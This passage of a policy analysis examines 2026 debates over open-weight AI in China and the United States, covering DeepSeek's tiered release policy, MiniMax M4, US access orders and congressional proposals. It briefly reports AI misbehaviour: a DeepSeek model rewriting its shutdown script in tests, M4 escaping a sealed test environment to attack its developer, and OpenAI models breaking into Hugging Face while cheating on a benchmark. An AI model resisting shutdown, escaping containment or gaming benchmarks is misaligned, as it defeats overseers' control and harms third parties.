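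Foreign customers have similar worries about China. Zhipu's Li Zixuan found that some Americans would not buy hosted access. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no data to China. Better models would not remove customers' distrust, because it concerns where the developer is based. Some customers might accept hosted access if nothing else were as good, but a foreign defence ministry surely would not.

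Another motive is to hurt American companies. Graham Webster observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's cheap and capable open models challenge the high prices of the American giants. That may appeal to leaders who resent American chip controls. Zhang and Xu add that American law has had trouble stopping published weights from spreading. This motive would vanish if China took the lead, because open models would then threaten the high prices of Chinese companies.

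We don't know how much weight Beijing gives to each of these reasons. Cheung and Wang see a calculated strategy, whereas Shao and Graylin think Chinese openness grew out of companies coping with a chip shortage. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the national AI plan of 2017, before the recent wave of large language models, so officials cannot have coined it as a tactic against OpenAI or Anthropic. This doesn't show that they backed openness on principle, since China was behind in AI in 2017 too. Endorsing open source was also less risky then, when it meant sharing software and technical advances across industries.

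### From a court roundtable to Kimi K3

The scholars at the May roundtable also discussed how to limit open release. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- **Basic, general-purpose technology.** The developer files a notice with the regulator.
- **Strategic and frontier technology.** The developer needs a security assessment and has to comply with export controls.
- **Core technology bearing on national security.** The developer in principle keeps it closed, or opens it only within a tightly controlled circle.

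Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a "negative list" instead. It would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that might help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or whose published parameters might help them find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the second condition would already rule out many strong coding models, including GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks on its own.

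The two schemes would treat a leading model differently. Chen's scheme sorts technology by its importance to the country, so it could restrict a harmless model just because it was strategically valuable, while Huang's sorts models by the damage people could do with them. Neither scheme is law, but both show that Chinese scholars were discussing limits while China was still behind.

Around the same time, the Commerce Ministry began talking to companies. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from early July, describes meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu). It relies on three unnamed sources, and neither the ministry nor the companies commented. The sources said the meetings covered limiting access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some not yet released.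 Officials also raised the possibility of making the theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters could not establish whether they would take effect.

The Chinese government can restrict foreigners' access to a closed, hosted model without affecting Chinese customers, but once a model's weights are published, anyone in China can send the files abroad. Seriously limiting overseas access would therefore mean not publishing the weights, even for Chinese users.

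Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, has said China needs a Mythos of its own. If China built one, it would have a reason not to release its weights, even while Chinese models were weaker overall. Fear of a stronger rival can therefore also lead a trailing country to keep its models closed.

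On July 16, about a week after the Reuters report, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. In blind tests by developers, it beat every rival at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let a company openly release such a capable model.

At the World AI Conference the next day, Xi said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some listeners concluded that China was committing itself to open weights whatever the risk. Webster rejects that reading. The line came from one of Xi's four "views", and the next was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability." At the end, Xi also called for better safeguards against loss of control. A Chinese official could therefore quote the speech to support either publishing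 a model or stopping it. China's rules on generative AI similarly commit the state to giving development and security equal weight.

Officials had at least ten days to intervene before Moonshot uploaded the full Kimi K3 weights on July 27, a day early. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly have stopped the release, by legal or other means, so it must have considered the risk acceptable. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2.

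One possible explanation comes from American and British government testers, who that month rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models, including Kimi K3, as significantly behind. A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another explanation, saying that most people lack the computers to run such large models on a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which has the computers, already has stronger models of its own.

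The engineer's argument works only while China trails. If a Chinese model became the best in the world, publishing it would give something new to the United States, which has the computers to use it. An official who accepted the argument in July 2026 would have to reconsider it once China took the lead, even if they cared only about China's safety, not profit or prestige.

By the end of July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the idea of tiered control to the public. But the government published no rules for tiered control, and the next detailed limits came from a company.

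### DeepSeek's three levels

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks. The company said it would keep releasing open-weight models but put its most capable ones through stricter checks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), observers have described the policy as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open weights. In an undated guide to its models, DeepSeek had justified open source as a way to promote "technological inclusivity". It now adds that open weights let users keep their data at home and help defenders protect themselves.

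The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Zhao Pengchao (赵鹏超, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* ("DeepSeek sets a 'threshold' for open source") that this includes cases where a model copies itself, seeks power or resists changes to its goals.

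For each risk, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. The answer to the last question depends on how people will use the model. DeepSeek can filter requests and replies on its own servers, but the downloaded weights do not include these filters. The company therefore approves hosted access and open release separately, and it turns the filters off when testing any model it plans to publish.

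DeepSeek recently commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate one of its V4 models. In 40% of trials without filters, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, compared with 12% with filters on. Testing only the hosted service would have missed much of the problem.

DeepSeek then compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. It compares them separately on each of the four risks and ignores overall rankings. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 80.

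| New model's score | Level | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | The model passes the standard safety evaluation |
| 70 | L2 | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a phased release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| 80 or more | L3 | The analysis also has to show a margin of safety below the red lines, which DeepSeek records internally |

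A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. The scores in the table are invented, because the company relies on expert judgment and sets no numerical limits. Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules! Not every model can be open-sourced"), notes that at L2 the company prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Changes to the training data are more likely to keep working than a filter on a server.

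A model that reaches L3 for even one risk faces the strictest conditions, so one that is excellent at chemistry but mediocre at coding could stay closed. If the remaining danger is too great, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It could then pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to iFeng's (凤凰网) *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

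Because the levels are relative, a model can move between them without changing. In the example, DeepSeek's model scores 70 and is at L2. If Moonshot published a model that scored 75, DeepSeek's would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could release it under the standard procedure. This makes sense for marginal risk, because criminals could already download something better. But each strong release by one company also makes the next company's release easier. If several developers adopted the same rule, they could take turns raising the level of danger that counts as normal. DeepSeek also records a model's cumulative contribution to risk, which might reveal the problem, but L1 has no absolute limit that would stop it.

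The top level, L3, depends on closed models in the same way. If DeepSeek overtook the American laboratories in hacking skill, every new flagship would start at L3, and the company would have to show that the model was safe before publishing it. DeepSeek could also reach L3 before China had a real lead, because it compares its models only with closed models that people can use through a controlled service. A stronger model that an American laboratory keeps to itself would not count.

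No outside body enforces any of this. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy, research, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the people who test models to be independent of those who release them. But Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek's strongest models face stricter review before open release"), doubts that companies will always keep their own promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will publish a summary of its tests and its reasons for each release, but it has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin, which outsiders would most need to check an L3 decision.

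### What MiniMax left out of M4

MiniMax launched M4 the same week. It places the model at the frontier of Chinese and open models, a more modest claim than having caught up with Anthropic or OpenAI. Customers could use M4 immediately through MiniMax's own service, but the company plans to publish the weights after safety evaluations by its own staff and outsiders, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

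MiniMax left some of M4's abilities out of the general release and will offer them separately to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions", as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* for the state-run Global Times. During testing, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. It also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It combined several weaknesses to escape from a sealed test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened. Ma does not specify which abilities MiniMax restricted, but the ones M4 showed in testing are the obvious candidates.

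How well the restriction survives publication will depend on how MiniMax built it. If MiniMax only trained M4 to refuse certain requests, people with the weights can undo that training. If it kept the relevant skills out of the published version, attackers would have to teach the model those skills, which takes more data, computing and expertise. The outside evaluators could test the restriction by trying to restore the restricted abilities before MiniMax releases the weights.

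M4 does not fit a simple version of the reversal claim, because MiniMax added restrictions while it was still behind the American laboratories, and it intends to publish the weights. Delaying their release by a few weeks also has commercial value, because anyone who wants to use M4 during that time has to pay MiniMax.

### Protecting an advantage or preventing harm

Whether a developer wants to protect an advantage or fears misuse, it would publish weights while behind and start withholding them near the frontier. Conditions like DeepSeek's, which get stricter as its models approach the best in the world, could therefore reflect either motive.

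The two motives are even harder to separate in a government. Webster notes that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security. A model that can break into banks could threaten the public, and it could also be a weapon that a government would not want to share. An official who keeps the model's weights closed may do so for both reasons.

There are cases in which the two kinds of developer would behave differently, though.

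| Situation | To protect an advantage | To prevent harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model leads overall but adds little danger | Keep the weights closed | Publish | None, since no Chinese model leads overall |
| A model trails overall but adds danger | Publish | Restrict it | MiniMax restricted parts of M4 |
| Closed foreign models overtake a withheld model | Publish, since the advantage has gone | Wait for open models or defences to catch up | None |
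| Only some users can have the strongest abilities | Choose domestic users | Choose trustworthy defenders, including foreign ones | MiniMax chose domestic institutions |
| Foreigners want hosted access to a closed model | Restrict it | Allow it with safeguards | The Commerce Ministry discussed limits |

The first case would be the most informative. DeepSeek's policy would allow it to publish the world's best model for translation or mathematics, for example, as long as the model did not approach the frontier in any of the four risk areas. If DeepSeek kept such a model closed anyway, caution would be a poor explanation. Coding may be less informative. Because coding is closely related to hacking, a model that leads in coding will often also reach L3 for cyberattacks. Coding is also among the most valuable abilities a model can have, so DeepSeek could then protect its most profitable product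 simply by following its safety policy.

The third case exposes a weakness in DeepSeek's rules. Suppose DeepSeek withholds a model at L3, and then Anthropic releases a stronger closed one. DeepSeek's model drops to L2, where publication is easier, even though the public still cannot download anything as dangerous. Anthropic's filters will block many of the requests that DeepSeek's model would answer. A rule based only on harm would count closed models less. DeepSeek could reply that defenders can use the stronger closed model to find and fix weaknesses before DeepSeek publishes its own. That is a fair point if defenders have had enough time, but the level drops as soon as the stronger model is released.

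MiniMax's choice of domestic institutions suggests that it wants to protect a Chinese advantage, but doesn't prove it. A Chinese company can check a Chinese institute more easily than a foreign one, and may fear that sharing hacking tools abroad would break export rules. American practice looked similar in July 2026, when Reuters reported that only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. Offering the restricted abilities to a vetted foreign hospital or software project would be good evidence that MiniMax is concerned about safety.

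So far the evidence of caution is stronger for the companies than for the ministry. DeepSeek examines risks that have little to do with sales, such as biological weapons, and paid for an outside evaluation with embarrassing results. Liang has also argued that publishing weights does little to weaken a developer's competitive position. If he is right, DeepSeek has little commercial reason to stop. The ministry, by contrast, discussed foreign access, the leak or theft of AI technology, and who may fund start-ups. These are the concerns of a government that regards its best models as a national asset, though worry about misuse may also have played a part.

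### Why Beijing may not have decided

Webster argues that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He wrote in August 2026, before DeepSeek published its policy, and the government still has not announced a general rule on open weights. This could be because officials are content with the present arrangement, disagree among themselves, or are waiting to see how dangerous the next models are.

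He also considers what might persuade them to act. He doubts that Beijing worries much about open models helping dissidents to organise against the Communist Party, though outsiders often raise this possibility. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, and the authorities watch those platforms closely. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights. Avoiding all this by running one of the best models at full capacity could require hardware worth millions of dollars.

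He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. A criminal abroad could download a Chinese model and use it against a Chinese bank without passing any of those identity checks. The July assessment suggested that Chinese models were still significantly behind in this area, but M4's results suggest that it may soon be out of date, if it isn't already.

Company policies may give the government time to decide. Ma mentions reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also introduced new safety restrictions. She quotes Liu Wei, a researcher in Beijing, who called the trend "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds for frontier systems." The Global Times would be unlikely to print that so approvingly if the leadership objected. Officials could later make rules like DeepSeek's compulsory, or adopt Chen's proposal and restrict strategically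 important models even when they are safe. Either would tighten limits on developers, but only Chen's proposal would stop the open release of a harmless model because China had taken the lead.

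## American support for open weights and its limits

Two US administrations from different parties have declined to restrict American open-weight models, and the present one promotes them. This conflicts with the simplest version of the reversal claim, under which the US government would already oppose publishing weights because the country has the strongest AI models. The government has been much stricter with the country's best closed models and has not decided what to do about Chinese open ones.

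### From tolerance to promotion

In July 2024, in a study for President Biden, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting the publication of weights "at this time". NTIA (2024) argued that open weights bring AI tools to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting publication, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be.

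The Biden administration kept to this advice in an export rule it issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Published weights needed no licence, because officials judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, so a strong open release could have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. It objected to the burden on American firms and the damage to relations with other countries, but not to the exemption for open weights.

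President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further. The White House wrote that America needed leading open models founded on American values, partly because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. Developers would still decide whether to publish their models, but the government would try to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get. The Commerce Department had already wanted to leave open models alone, so the new element was the ambition to have the best ones. That is a smaller change than the shift away from closed models that Daniels and Dohmen (2026) describe in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*.

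DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, which makes the effect of Chinese competition hard to separate from that of the new administration. The events of 2026 are better evidence, because the president stayed the same while Chinese models gained users. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. In November two senior House Republicans asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The sponsors of both proposals presented them as responses to China.

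### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, which lets the government restrict who uses them. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

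The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no laboratory could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone. We have only the company's account, because the department has not published its reasoning.

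Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. On June 30 it announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it began restoring access the next day.

Commerce could shut Fable 5 down in an evening because Anthropic alone controlled access to the model. It could not have done the same to GLM-5.2, whose weights Zhipu released the day after the order. Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restrictions on American models. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and revealed a "kill switch" that would make foreigners wary of American AI. It gives no figures for how many users changed suppliers, but a foreign company choosing one that week had an obvious reason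 to prefer a model whose weights it could keep.

The order is hard to reconcile with support for strong open models. Officials acted over what seems to have been one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with further training. If the government applied the June standard consistently, it could not let an American company release the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5.

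Two months later, however, the White House took a relaxed view of open weights. Its new AI framework lets companies volunteer closed models for government review and does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a "closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. The conflict between the June order and the August framework has mattered little so far because American companies have not published models that strong on release, but it would become a practical problem as soon as one of them wanted to.

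### The fight that followed Kimi K3

Some officials had wanted to keep Chinese open models out of American companies since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, describes four plans. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and separately drafted restrictions under its supply-chain powers. Security officials considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about harming innovation stopped all four plans.

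The idea came back after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. By then some officials who had resisted it, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Senior officials discussed sanctions and trade bans, then backed off for the time being when technology companies objected, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

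The administration publicly defended open weights but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, or training its own model on Fable's output. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that treating these issues separately would let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for large-scale covert copying.

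On July 24, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the government not to restrict open models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) gives 35, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by August 2. Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

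The signatories argue that open weights let a factory or hospital choose a suitable model for each job, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, provide shared training data and avoid "premature restrictions".

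The letter does not mention China, which helps explain how it attracted so many supporters. A company that wants to keep using Kimi could sign it, and so could a company that wants its own open models to replace Kimi. DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, and Amazon, which was about to compete with those models, both signed.

An incident that month supported the signatories' case. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, security safeguards blocked their requests, so they used open models that they could run themselves.

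Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals misusing them. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

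He disagreed with the signatories about defence. He wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing protection would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face incident is not evidence against this, because a company can investigate a break-in or repair its software far faster than a country can vaccinate its people. Open weights may therefore help defenders in cybersecurity but still be too dangerous in biology.

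R Street also doubts that keeping a model private prevents others from gaining its capabilities. Within weeks of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results on the same software using older open-weight models, some of which worked together. But the firms already knew that the software contained serious flaws, which made the flaws easier to find, so the results probably overstate how easy Mythos was to match.

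### The House chairmen would keep openness and exclude China

In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, began investigating American companies that build on Chinese models. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also asked whether American policy left businesses to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

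Their report, published on November 20, concluded that it did. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partner found no American open-weight model that competed at the price and performance customers wanted. The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, have companies list the AI components in their products, and set up an American open-weight initiative. They also want federal agencies to use American open models, to give private buyers confidence.

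Their main comparison is with Huawei, whose cheap equipment small American phone companies kept buying after Congress's first warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison has some merit, because a company can rename a model, adapt it and build it into another product, so that nobody knows where it came from. But the chairmen themselves say replacing a model can take months, while removing the Huawei equipment took years.

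The chairmen in effect accept the reversal claim for China. They expect cheap Chinese models to become expensive once companies depend on them. As evidence, they cite the new licences for large commercial users and Beijing's reported talks about limiting foreign access. They do not consider whether the United States would do the same.

Some of their reasons for excluding Chinese models also count against American ones. They warn that someone with a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model, but the same is true of American open models. Concerns about hidden behaviour or Beijing's influence over developers are specific to China and are a better argument for treating the two countries' models differently.

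They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring Chinese models from American government work would protect agencies from untrustworthy models, but it would not have prevented those attacks because it would not stop criminals from using the models.

### Ergo as the American alternative

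Amazon released Ergo on December 1, eleven days after the chairmen's report. Amazon (2026) says the model ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests in its announcement. Ergo solved 65.4% of Amazon's private software-engineering tasks, compared with 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. But Kimi scored higher on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported.

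Amazon argues that its private tasks are the more objective measure because it kept them out of the training data. That is fair, but Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses, and a model its engineers built for such work should do well on them. Ergo averaged $1.41 and about 14 minutes per task, compared with $1.58 and about 22 minutes for Kimi, so an American company that switched from Kimi to Ergo might not pay more.

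Ergo could therefore weaken resistance to restrictions on Chinese models. A ban on Kimi would have raised costs for many businesses when it had no comparable American substitute, but fewer of them have reason to object now that one is available at a similar price. However, The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warns of trade-offs in Ergo's performance and licence.

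*AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon sells hosted access to Ergo through its Bedrock cloud service and is testing a much faster version on its own Trainium chips. Because Amazon has many ways to profit from a free model, it would have a reason to keep publishing even if Ergo became the best open model, although it might hesitate if Ergo could compete with the strongest closed ones.

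### Who makes money from each policy

| Policy | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all open models alone | Chip and cloud companies, and businesses that want cheap models | Laboratories that sell closed models |
| Restrict only Chinese open models | Closed laboratories and American open-weight developers | Businesses that use Chinese models and companies that host them |
| Subsidise American open models | Their developers, chip and cloud companies, and business users | Closed laboratories and Chinese developers |
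| Test all highly capable models before release | Laboratories whose safeguards depend on hosted access | Developers of the strongest open models |
| Cut foreigners off from the best closed models | Open-weight developers, especially Chinese ones | The laboratories that own the closed models |

Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the money. Closed laboratories would gain a great deal if some of that work moved to their paid services. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's unnamed sources said leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months.

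The companies' public positions fit this pattern only loosely. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, yet both signed the letter. They gave up little by signing, since it didn't commit anyone to publishing their best work. Anthropic would gain from a ban on Chinese models, but Amodei called such a ban useless against his main concerns. His proposal for compulsory testing could still help Anthropic, because a closed model can pass with filters that users could remove from an open one after release. But removable filters also make open models riskier, so Anthropic's possible benefit doesn't show that the tests are a bad idea.

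Nvidia and businesses that simply want cheap AI have little stake in which country is ahead. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### If American open models took the lead

The US government set a precedent in 2024 when it did not restrict open weights even though American companies had both the strongest open-weight model and the best closed models. Meta had published that open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, a week before NTIA advised against restrictions. The benefits that NTIA listed for small firms and researchers did not depend on China being ahead.

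Under the 2024 policy, the government did not subsidise open models or make leadership in them a national goal. If American open models led again, support might return to something like that policy. Congress would find it harder to justify federal computing for their developers without a Chinese lead to overcome, though competition for users abroad would still give it some reason to help.

The precedent is weaker for models much more dangerous than Llama was. NTIA explicitly left room for restrictions if the evidence changed. But an American company could retake the open frontier without publishing anything close to the best closed model. On Raschka's scale, a score of 345 would put an American model ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro but well behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368. The government could welcome that release and still object to one that scored 365.

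American policy towards China gives the United States a reason to object to the release of frontier model weights. It restricts chip sales to slow Chinese AI, and its officials complain when Chinese companies learn from the output of American models. Publishing a frontier model's weights would give those companies far more than its output does. The release would be legal with the owner's consent, but it would still shrink the American lead.

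Supporters of open release reply that foreign users would turn to China. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send users towards Chinese models, which it says accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. This is a strong argument against closing all American models, but a weaker one against holding back the few best, because most users could manage with the next best.

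### If China took the overall lead

China's lead in open models is the closest test so far of how America would respond to falling behind in AI. American politicians responded by calling for more support for American open models and more restrictions on Chinese ones. They would probably push harder for both if China also had the best models overall. American developers would need new ways to attract users, and the government would want foreign countries to have an alternative to Chinese technology.

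The companies might not follow. Chinese laboratories publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve every customer themselves, and American laboratories would probably still have plenty. Even an American laboratory that fell behind could keep selling a closed model to customers that cannot use a Chinese service, such as the Pentagon, much as ByteDance relies on its home market in China. Trailing companies have a mixed record, which makes it hard to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

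Fear could also make Washington more secretive, just as Mythos may have made Beijing more secretive. If a Chinese model were better than any American one at breaking into computer systems, American officials might be just as reluctant to publish the closest American equivalent. Publishing American weights would also not prevent China from training a powerful model in secret and giving it only to its army and security services, which is Amodei's greatest worry.

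The United States will most likely support ordinary open models more strongly and control those with military uses more tightly. The reversal claim is right that a country has more reason to promote open models when it is losing users to a rival's. But a country that feels threatened may also want to keep its most powerful models to itself, whether it is ahead or behind.

### What could slow a change

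Courts might treat a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges sided with him. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A judge could decide that weights are different, because programmers exchange ideas by reading source code but not by reading the numbers that make up a model's weights.

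Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging government agencies in court, so a developer would probably have to rely on the Constitution. Even a good case might be decided too late to help. Anthropic complied with the June order the same day, and the government lifted it after 18 days, sooner than most lawsuits would have ended.

A president who tried to ban Chinese models could also face a legal obstacle. In 2020 judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the emergency law he used does not let presidents restrict imports of informational materials. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Restrictions on Chinese weights would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress had approved them.

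Congress could also give open models more lasting protection by writing clear conditions for any ban into law, or by paying for computing that universities and start-ups come to depend on. So far there are only proposals. A new Congress sits from January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. The executive branch can act much faster, as it did in June.

Business opposition has so far been the most effective check on restrictions. It helped to stop the trade bans that officials discussed in July, and by November the administration was considering a much milder rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. But the companies that resisted the bans were defending their access to cheap models. Fewer of them would have a direct interest in fighting for the release of a frontier American model, especially if good open models that were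 only slightly less capable were still available.

Researchers have less money but could be good plaintiffs. Bernstein was a graduate student when he sued, and a law professor, Peter Junger, brought the encryption case of 2000 because he wanted to publish programs for his course. A ban would affect researchers' work only gradually, though, because they could keep using the weights they already have.

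These protections apply only to government limits. The Action Plan leaves each release decision to the developer, so Amazon or Meta could keep its next model closed without any change in the law. American companies could stop releasing open models altogether even if official support for openness stayed the same.

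## What a change of position would mean for international limits on release

A country can keep its own weights private without an international agreement, and needs one only to stop developers in other countries from publishing theirs. A limit on release can therefore apply equally to the leader and a trailing country and still disadvantage the trailing country far more.

### One rule, two prices

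If the United States and China promised that nobody in either country would publish the weights of a model above a certain capability level, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would carry on much as before, because they already keep their best models closed. Moonshot and DeepSeek would lose their main way of winning users. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) reports that Chinese models account for more than half of American companies' usage on the marketplace OpenRouter. Many of those companies would probably not have tried a Chinese model that ran only on its developer's own servers.

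The promise would also restrict the United States, because Amazon, Meta and Nvidia publish models. But the best American open-weight model is weaker than the best Chinese one, so a capability limit could block the next Kimi model while still allowing the next Ergo.

### When both sides would sign

Imagine that a state has to decide now whether to accept a limit that takes effect in a few years, when it may be ahead or behind. Its decision depends on three quantities:

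- b is what it loses if the limit binds while it is behind.
- h is what it gains from its rivals' restraint, for example because criminals have fewer dangerous models to download.
- q is the probability that it will be ahead.

If the state is ahead, it loses nothing, because it would have kept its models closed anyway. It therefore accepts if

h > (1 − q)b

With b = 10 and h = 4, a state accepts only if it thinks its chance of being ahead is above 60%. Two rivals cannot both have a chance that high, so both will accept only if at least one of them overestimates its chances. If h is above 5, both can accept when each has an even chance of leading.

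| Gain from restraint, h | Chance of leading that a state needs | When both accept, if they agree on the odds |
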